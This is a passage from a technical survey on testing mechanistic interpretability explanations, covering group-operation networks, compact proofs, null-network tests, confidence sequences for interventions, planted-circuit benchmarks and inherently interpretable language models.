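In 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on the permutations of six objects, more than 99% of neurons had inputs concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one). Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks, but this test is easy to pass because it removes only about one neuron per network.

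Stander and colleagues found no sign of a matrix lookup or matrix multiplication, except for the one-dimensional sign representation. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits the coset account equally well, because the number of cosets that $xy$ and $z$ share also correlates with the trace. The two accounts describe different algorithms, since $S_5$ has 156 subgroups but only seven irreducible representations, and most subgroups involve several representations at once.

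They also tested their account with interventions, such as swapping the weights for $x$ and $y$ or reversing the sign of one set, and all the results matched their predictions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so these networks cannot use the coset algorithm.

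| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for $x$ and $y$ | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one set | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both sets | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values in the neurons | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention had seemed the most informative because it lowered the loss, which the matrix algorithm does not predict. But it also lowered the loss for addition modulo 53. Setting negative sums to zero replaces each sum $s$ with $(s+|s|)/2$. In the circuit Wu and colleagues describe, the $s/2$ parts cancel across neurons, so switching to $|s|$ roughly doubles the scores and makes the network more confident in answers that were already right.

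### The structure both accounts missed

For three objects, the largest irreducible representation consists of the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. Each permutation moves the triangle onto itself and rearranges its corners. Wu and colleagues found sets of vectors in the weights of trained networks that permutations rearrange among themselves in the same way, and called them ρ-sets. In $S_5$ networks, the simplest ρ-set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

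The circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair $(b, b')$ of vectors in the set, or several that together do the work of one. The neuron for a pair contributes the following amount to the score of $z$:

$$-\,b^\top\rho(z)\,b'\;\text{ReLU}\big[b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\big]$$

The vector $a$ is the same for every pair. Changing $x$ or $y$ only rearranges the vectors in the set, and the sum includes every pair, so the total depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$. That product is the identity, the permutation that moves nothing, exactly when $z=xy$.

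The triangle gives a small example with nine pairs. Let the corners be unit vectors, and let $a$ have inner products of 1, 0 and −1 with them. The right answer then scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1. These scores are the same for all 36 inputs, so the right answer always scores at least 1.5 more than any wrong one. The traces in the matrix algorithm would be 2 for the right answer, 0 for three wrong ones and −1 for the other two. They explain 80% of the variance in the circuit's scores, although the circuit never computes a trace. The 84.8% that Chughtai and colleagues reported is therefore weaker evidence for their algorithm than it looks.

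Both earlier teams were right about individual neurons. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the ρ-set form if and only if they use a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Neither earlier team described how the neurons fit together, with one neuron for every pair and the same $a$ in all of them.

The new account also explains why networks in the first study learned one representation by 4×4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-sets for the two have 5 and 10 vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the more frequently learned representation and 100 for the other.

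Later theory supports part of this description. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, with input and output weights related much as Wu and colleagues observed. The theorem applies to networks that square their sums and train on every pair. For groups such as $S_5$, where the order of multiplication matters, it describes neurons one at a time and doesn't show that they will cover every pair with a shared $a$. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the simple form of each neuron's weights as essentially Wu and colleagues' main claim, but the argument that all inputs have the same scores also needs the shared $a$ and the full set of pairs.

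### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts with compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The researcher writes a program that takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must never exceed the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. A record of the program's run is then a formal proof of the bound, and a faster program gives a shorter proof.

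Two such programs use no explanation of the network. One returns 0% immediately, and the other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy. An explanation is useful if it gives a bound close to the exact accuracy with much less computation. Gross and colleagues measured this trade-off on small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about $2^{47}$ operations and gives an accuracy of 99.92%. A proof based on a partial explanation takes about $2^{25}$ operations and guarantees at least 95.3%. Proofs that rely on more of the explanation take about $2^{21}$, but their best average guarantee is about 70%, because the networks do not follow the explanation exactly.

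For a group network, the proof has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which the right answer wins in the idealised network.
3. For each input, calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs on which the difference is too small to overturn the margin.

With ρ-sets, the margin is the same for every input, so the second step takes a single run. In the triangle example, the margin is 1.5. Suppose each score can be off by at most 0.7 on some input. In the worst case, the right score falls by 0.7 and a wrong one rises by 0.7. The right score is still 0.1 higher, so the input counts. If the limit is 0.8, the two errors could total 1.6, so the input doesn't count, although the network may well get it right.

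Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and computed the bounds:

| Basis of the bound | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Cosets | 0% | – |
| ρ-sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-sets, 55 networks with no known departure from the explanation | 91.7% | – |

Proofs based on the ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and were about three times as fast as running every input. In theory the speedup grows with the size of the group, because the proof's computation time grows with the square of the number of elements, while the time to check every input grows with the cube. The measured times exclude the search for the explanation, which Wu and colleagues ran several times per network, keeping the version with the highest bound. This selection does not overstate accuracy, as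 it would with an ordinary score, because every bound is true.

The coset account gave a bound of 0% in every experiment, even on networks trained without an output bias, a term the account does not mention. Wu and colleagues report no separate bound for the matrix algorithm, which treats the multiplication step as a black box and so offers no shortcut for checking that step.

### Reading a weak bound

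The average of 50.4% combines two very different groups of networks. In 45 of them, inspection showed that $a$ varied between neurons or that some pairs of vectors were missing. The other 55 averaged 91.7%. Since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%, the 45 that didn't fit the explanation must have received bounds of almost zero. Wu and colleagues say they found the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to prove good bounds.

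In most of the earlier cases, a method could score well even when the model did not fit its assumptions. Here the proof assumes the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is wrong, the idealised network will usually have a small margin or be far from the real one, and either lowers the bound. An explanation that lists the answer to every input could still give a perfect bound, but checking the list would take as long as running the network on every input. The bound therefore has to be judged together with the time needed to check the explanation.

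A tight bound that takes little compute is strong evidence for an explanation, but a weak bound may only mean that the proof is poor. Turning an informal account into a program requires choices, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions for the coset proof may have been needlessly harsh. The coset account describes individual neurons correctly, and the 0% bound does not refute it. The ρ-set results are similarly ambiguous. If 45 of the 55 conforming networks have bounds of 95% or more, the bounds for the other ten must average between 54% and 77%. These weaker bounds could come from an unnoticed departure from the explanation or from a loose estimate of the error.

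The result also depends on whether the proof bounds the networks' accuracy or their loss. Wu and colleagues' methods gave no meaningful bounds on loss. The explanation also fits networks trained on some groups much less often. Of the networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% departed from it.

### Scaling beyond small networks

In a proof about a network, worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues replaced each of several matrices with a simpler approximation and had to assume that the small errors would combine in the most damaging way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers.

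Most progress has come from explaining another component of a small network. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add numbers modulo 59. They found that the neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. This let them bound the neuron layer's error without running every input, in time proportional to the layer's number of weights.

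*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. In practice, someone still had to write a proof by hand for each network and task.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) proposes automating this step with crosscoders, sparse dictionaries that reconstruct several layers from one set of latents. The proof treats each latent as if it passed through a layer alone, then adds a bound on the error from interactions between latents. In a small language model that writes simple stories, the strongest latent at a neuron accounted on average for only 30% of the total size of the latents' contributions. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. The method gives informative bounds for single MLP layers, but still not for the whole model.

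*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses software for verifying neural networks to find circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a chosen region of inputs. The guarantee covers untested inputs, but only within that region.

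## Tests that apply to every method, and what to do when one fails

Nobody can yet write a useful compact proof for a large language model, so researchers usually rely on tests that sample inputs or interventions. The tests below work with trees, probes, dictionaries and alignment maps. They catch different errors, so an explanation can pass one and fail another.

### Comparing the target with null networks

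*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with null networks, which are known to lack the mechanism in question, into a statistical test:

1. Choose the score, such as a probe's accuracy, before looking at any results.
2. Build $B$ null networks.
3. Run the complete analysis on each one, including any search for the best layer or setting.
4. Count the null networks that score at least as high as the target, and compute

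$$p=\frac{1+\text{number scoring at least as high}}{B+1}$$

If the target were another null network, each of the $B+1$ networks would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the target would have it with probability $1/(B+1)$. With 20 null networks, this is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one null network matches the target's score, $p$ rises to 0.095. Someone who tests 12 layers separately and corrects for the multiple tests needs a $p$ of at most 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 null networks.

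The paper applies the test to linear probes on BERT. Probes that judged whether film reviews were positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not clearly beat probes on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of the model at any layer. Probes for parts of speech clearly beat their counterparts on the random copies only in the middle layers. According to the paper, layers that show no clear advantage may still contain the information, because much of it is already readable from the input and survives a pass through random layers.

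The right null depends on the claim:

| Null | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Training produced the result |
| Random weights in some layers | Those layers contributed to it |
| Rotated activations | Individual neurons matter, not just the space they span |
| Shuffled labels | The score reflects a real link to the label, not memorisation |
| Partly trained network | The result depends on later training |

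In the paper's experiment on spatial information, for example, the trained token embeddings alone gave an R squared of about 0.45. The paper kept these embeddings in its null because, with random weights throughout, information already in the embeddings would have seemed to come from the later layers. The final trained layers still did clearly better than the null with trained embeddings.

Some nulls are useless for some methods. For example, a linear probe scores the same on rotated activations, because its weights can rotate with them. If the null networks were made by rotating the target's activations, they would all match the target's score, and $p$ would be 1 whatever the target had learned.

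A low $p$ shows that the target scores better than the null networks, but the explanation may still fit badly. The linear probes for black and white discs in Othello misclassified a fifth of the squares, yet they would probably have passed this test because they did better on the trained network than on the random one.

### Refitting on reweighted inputs

If a description holds for every input, it should stay the same whichever inputs get the most weight in the fit. Buja and colleagues turn this into a test for regression coefficients. The researcher gives more weight to examples in one range of a variable, refits, and repeats this for other ranges. A coefficient that changes by more than sampling noise is misspecified. One way to measure the noise is to resample the data many times with replacement and see how much the change in the coefficient varies.

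Refitting on smaller parts of the range needs no new data. The line through the parabola between 1 and 2 has an R squared of 0.99, but refitting on each half of the interval gives slopes of 2.5 and 3.5, which shows that the relationship is curved.

The test would also have caught the problem in Othello, at least in the simplified version where the activations store who owns a disc and whose turn it is. If Black is about to move in a share $q$ of positions, the best linear coefficient of ownership for predicting a disc's colour is

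$$2q-1$$

When Black and White are each about to move in half of the positions, the coefficient is 0 and the probe's result is null. Weighting the data so that Black is about to move in three quarters of positions gives 0.5, and weighting it equally far toward White gives −0.5, a change of sign that is unlikely to be noise.

For probes on large networks, comparing the refitted probes' predictions on a common set of inputs is safer than comparing their weights. Many different sets of weights can read the same information from thousands of activations, so the weights may change even when the probe's behaviour does not. The same applies to trees, since two different trees can compute the same function.

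Buja and colleagues recommend weights that depend on the variable whose coefficient is in question, because they expect those to reveal the most. They also note that a coefficient that stays the same as the weights change does not prove that the model is well specified. For example, with parity on ten bits, however heavily we weight the inputs in which one bit is 1, the other nine bits remain evenly balanced, and so does the parity. The best small tree is still no better than a constant, so the test does not detect the misspecification.

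### Widening the class

A more direct way to look for misfit is to fit a richer class of explanations, such as deeper trees or nonlinear probes, and see how much the score improves. The score can also improve because the richer explanation computes more of the result itself, so the researcher makes the same change on a null network and compares the two gains.

In Othello, adding a hidden layer to the probe cut the lowest error rate by 18.7 points on the trained network and by at most 1.7 on the random one, a clear sign of misfit. A control task with randomly assigned parts of speech allows a similar comparison. On ELMo's first layer, adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so there was no sign that the linear probe had missed anything. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the linear probe already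 scored 97.2% on the real task and had little room to improve.

The wider class also has to include the form the model uses. For example, an ordinary nonlinear probe hardly helped on the small GRUs that stored sequences by magnitude. But a class that is too flexible makes the test uninformative, as happened with the most complex alignment maps, so it helps to compare gains at several levels of complexity.

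### Fresh interventions with valid intervals

An IIA from a few thousand swaps is an estimate, and it is biased upwards if those swaps helped to fit the alignment map. The remedy is to draw new swaps and report an interval. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps $n$ in advance, a standard 95% interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

to either side of the estimate, or 0.019 for 5,000 swaps. But researchers often watch the results arrive and stop when they look convincing, which invalidates the interval.

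*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) solves this problem with confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any point. A simple version divides the 5% chance of error among all possible stopping points, which widens the interval at 5,000 swaps to 0.046 on either side.

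A more efficient version works like a series of bets. Suppose a gambler starts with one coin and bets that an explanation disagrees with the network on fewer than 10% of tests. If the true rate is 10%, the bets are fair and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 coins, so reaching 20 is good evidence against a rate of 10%. Under Asiaee's betting rule, each agreement multiplies the gambler's money by at most 1.05, so reaching 20 coins takes at least 62 agreements in a row. In the experiments, an explanation that never failed needed 64 agreements. If the number of tests had been fixed in advance, 29 agreements with no failures would have been enough.

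Asiaee applied the method to smaller versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version kept only the 256 units whose activations varied most, out of 512 in a hidden layer. Each test replaced some of these units' activations with their values on another image, in both the original network and the smaller one, and compared the predicted digits. The networks agreed on 99.0% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being replaced, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures describe the same pair of networks, so a fidelity score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states how the interventions were drawn.

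Valid intervals also help decide whether one explanation is really better than another. With 256 units and a 50% chance of replacement, merging units gave 3.3 percentage points less disagreement than deleting random ones. The simple method's margin of error was 6.7 points, too large to detect that difference, while the betting method's was 1.6 points, which is small enough.

Researchers can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so they still estimate the original average. This did not save tests in Asiaee's comparison. Random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that a poor explanation was poor, while two targeted methods needed 118 and 201. Certifying a good explanation took 1,217 tests with random sampling and 1,708 and 3,800 with the targeted methods. The comparison used only five random seeds, and the number of tests varied widely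 between them.

An interval accounts for the sampling error in a score. Asiaee acknowledges that the interval cannot show whether the score measures the right thing or whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

### Networks with planted mechanisms

The most direct check on a method is to try it on a network whose mechanism is known. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) train a model to do indirect object identification, a sentence-completion task, using a circuit chosen in advance. They follow an earlier benchmark, InterpBench.

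Each method's score measures how well it ranks the true circuit's connections above all others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings should average 0.5. The methods are also run on GPT-2, where nobody knows the true circuit. There, the test measures how far the behaviour of the circuits found is from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes.

| Method | Planted circuit, ranking score (higher is better) | GPT-2, distance from full model (lower is better) |
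|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Swapping activations on one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Estimating the effect of each swap from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| The same, with gradients averaged over several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Comparing activations without any swaps | 0.71 | 0.42 |

Swapping one connection at a time gave the best circuits on GPT-2 but ranked the planted connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because the method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and because it measures each connection separately, so it can miss effects that depend on several. The ranking score is also noisy, as the 0.44 for random rankings shows. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a method that finds well-behaved circuits also finds the right connections.

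A negative result is harder to interpret in an ordinary network than in a planted one, where the researcher knows which variables are present and how they are stored. Mueller and colleagues looked for a "carry the one" variable in how Gemma 2 2B adds two-digit numbers, and every method performed at chance. They could not tell whether the variable was absent or stored nonlinearly.

To test specifically for misfit, a researcher should plant a mechanism that lies outside the method's hypothesis class. For example, they could give a tree-distillation method a network that computes parity in a small region, or a linear probe a network that stores tokens by magnitude. If the method still returns its usual kind of explanation with a good score, the score does not detect this type of misfit.

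A method that succeeds on a planted circuit may not succeed on natural ones, because training a network to follow a chosen algorithm can produce an unusually tidy layout. This happened in the networks that Sutter and colleagues trained to evaluate logical expressions.

### Rare regions

Any test that samples inputs can miss a region where the explanation fails. If the region has a probability of 0.1%, the chance that 1,000 random inputs all fall outside it is

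$$(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

Reducing this chance to 5% takes 2,995 inputs. The number needed is about 3 divided by the region's probability, so a region that contains one input in a million needs about 3 million.

Interchange interventions can be better or worse at revealing a failure, depending on its cause. A thousand swaps use 2,000 inputs, so if a swap fails whenever either input is in the region, the chance of seeing no failure falls to 14%. If a swap fails only when both inputs are in the region, that chance is 99.9%.

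Someone who suspects a particular region can deliberately draw about 100 of the 1,000 inputs from it. Only a proof or an exhaustive check covers regions that nobody has thought of, and neither is practical for large networks.

### Why several explanations can fit perfectly

More than one explanation can pass all these tests. The tests compare an explanation's answers with the network's, so two explanations that give the same answers will get the same results, no matter how much data the researcher collects. For the tiny network with two interchangeable nodes, the paper on dead salmons proves that a researcher cannot choose between the nodes by preferring one kind of explanation if that preference treats both nodes alike.

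Asiaee's experiments on GPT-2 Small show the same difficulty in a language model. The task was again indirect object identification, and the five candidate circuits contained between 3 and 13 attention heads. Asiaee corrupted each prompt, restored the original activations of the heads in the circuit, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. Each circuit restored an average of between 95.9% and 97.2% of that preference, and all were certified above 95% after at most 1,545 tests. These precise results don't settle whether the mechanism consists of 3 heads or 13.

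A question can separate rival explanations only if their predictions differ on it. Adding such questions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. A researcher should therefore write down the plausible rivals and look for an intervention on which their predictions differ. In a large network, the researcher may not know in advance which intervention that is. If no experiment separates the rivals, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

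### Claiming less, widening the class or reporting the remainder

The easiest response to a failed test is to narrow the claim. For example, a linear probe can read parts of speech from BERT's outer layers, which may be all that an application needs, even though this does not show that those layers learned to identify parts of speech. A researcher can also restrict the claim to the inputs on which the explanation works, if a rule for recognising those inputs holds up on new ones.

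Widening the class makes sense when the gain is much larger on the target than on a null network. The result is usually harder to read. A wider class is also more likely to fit by accident, so the researcher has to repeat the null comparison with it.

When no readable class fits the model, an explanation can still be useful if it comes with a description of what it leaves out. Circuits can include error nodes for this purpose, and a decision tree can show its fidelity at each leaf. The description is most useful when it shows where the errors occur as well as their total, because a total error of 2% calls for a different decision if it is concentrated in one group of patients than if it is spread evenly over all inputs.

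### Training the network to fit the form

Researchers can change the network instead of the explanation. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) trained networks that small decision trees can imitate. During training, they repeatedly fitted trees to the network and penalised it if the trees needed many questions to reach an answer. Tree fitting is not differentiable, so they trained small auxiliary networks to predict the number of questions from the main network's weights, and used those predictions as the penalty.

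A single small tree for all inputs would have reduced accuracy too much, so Wu and colleagues divided the inputs into regions, such as patients at different levels of risk, and fitted a tree to each. The penalty applied mainly to the regions with the most complex trees, so that the network could not offset one complicated region by oversimplifying another.

Across six datasets, the trees agreed with the networks on 87.6% to 91.0% of inputs, with an average of 89%. A stronger penalty brought agreement close to 100% but lowered accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not aim for perfect agreement, because a network that always agrees with its trees has no advantage over them. The disagreement is therefore partly deliberate, but someone who uses the trees to predict the network's output will still be wrong on roughly one input in nine.

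Recent work applies the same idea to language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters built by the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, the model represents its internal state as a sum of concept vectors and a remainder. Some vectors belong to a library of more than 33,000 concepts that the researchers had labelled in the training data. Others belong to unlabelled concepts that the model learned for itself. Because the output step is linear, the score of each possible next token is exactly

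$$\text{known concepts} + \text{unknown concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

The arithmetic is exact because the model does add up these terms. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts contribute 87.6% of the total and the remainder 12.4%. The 87.6% includes unlabelled concepts, which outnumber labelled ones three to one, so it does not measure how much of the total a person could understand.

The calculation adds absolute values, as completeness scores for circuits do. If known concepts contribute +5 to a token's score, unknown concepts −4, and the remainder +1, the remainder is 10% of the sum of absolute values but half of the final score of 2.

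Madsen and colleagues could have raised the figure to 100% by removing the remainder, but they kept it because removing it made the model noticeably less capable in a smaller test. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This is a modest loss in performance for an exact breakdown of the output, although the comparison also reflects differences in training data and design, not just the effect of the concepts.

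The breakdown is only as informative as the labels. Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each label matched the tokens that its concept promotes most, and the average rating was 3.8 out of 5. They also warn that a concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender. The label would then be incomplete, even though the concept's contribution to the output would still be exact. The layers that determine which concepts are present remain an ordinary transformer, which Madsen and colleagues do not claim to explain.

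Training for interpretability also produces a new network, so this method cannot explain a model already in use. Someone who trains an interpretable replacement still has to check that it behaves acceptably.

### What a report should state

Asiaee and the paper on dead salmons both recommend what to include in a report, and their lists overlap heavily. The table combines the two lists and uses Asiaee's results to fill in each item for the smaller digit network.

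| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The inputs | Handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset |
| The questions | Which digit does the network predict when each retained unit has a 10% chance of taking its value from another image? |
| The class of explanations | Networks that keep 256 of the 512 units in one layer |
| The remaining error | A different digit in 1.0% of tests |
| The uncertainty | At least 95% agreement, with 95% confidence, after 252 tests |
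| A baseline | Keeping 256 random units gives an error of 4.6% |
| Rival explanations | Merging units instead of deleting them gives an error of 1.6% |
| Known failures | The error is 31.1% when each unit has a 50% chance of replacement |

The baseline most affects how to interpret the result. A random choice of units already reaches 95.4% agreement, so the 99.0% for this choice is weaker support than it would seem without the baseline. A report should also state whether the claim is about prediction, the effect of interventions, or the mechanism itself. The digit results support a claim about these interventions, and a close rival is a reason not to claim more.

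If a researcher tried many layers, circuits or settings, the report should give the number tried and widen the confidence intervals to account for it. The simplest correction is to divide the permitted chance of error by that number.

None of this prevents a researcher from choosing inputs and questions that favour a preferred explanation, but readers can see the choice. The paper on dead salmons doesn't ask for the same rigour in exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses for later testing.
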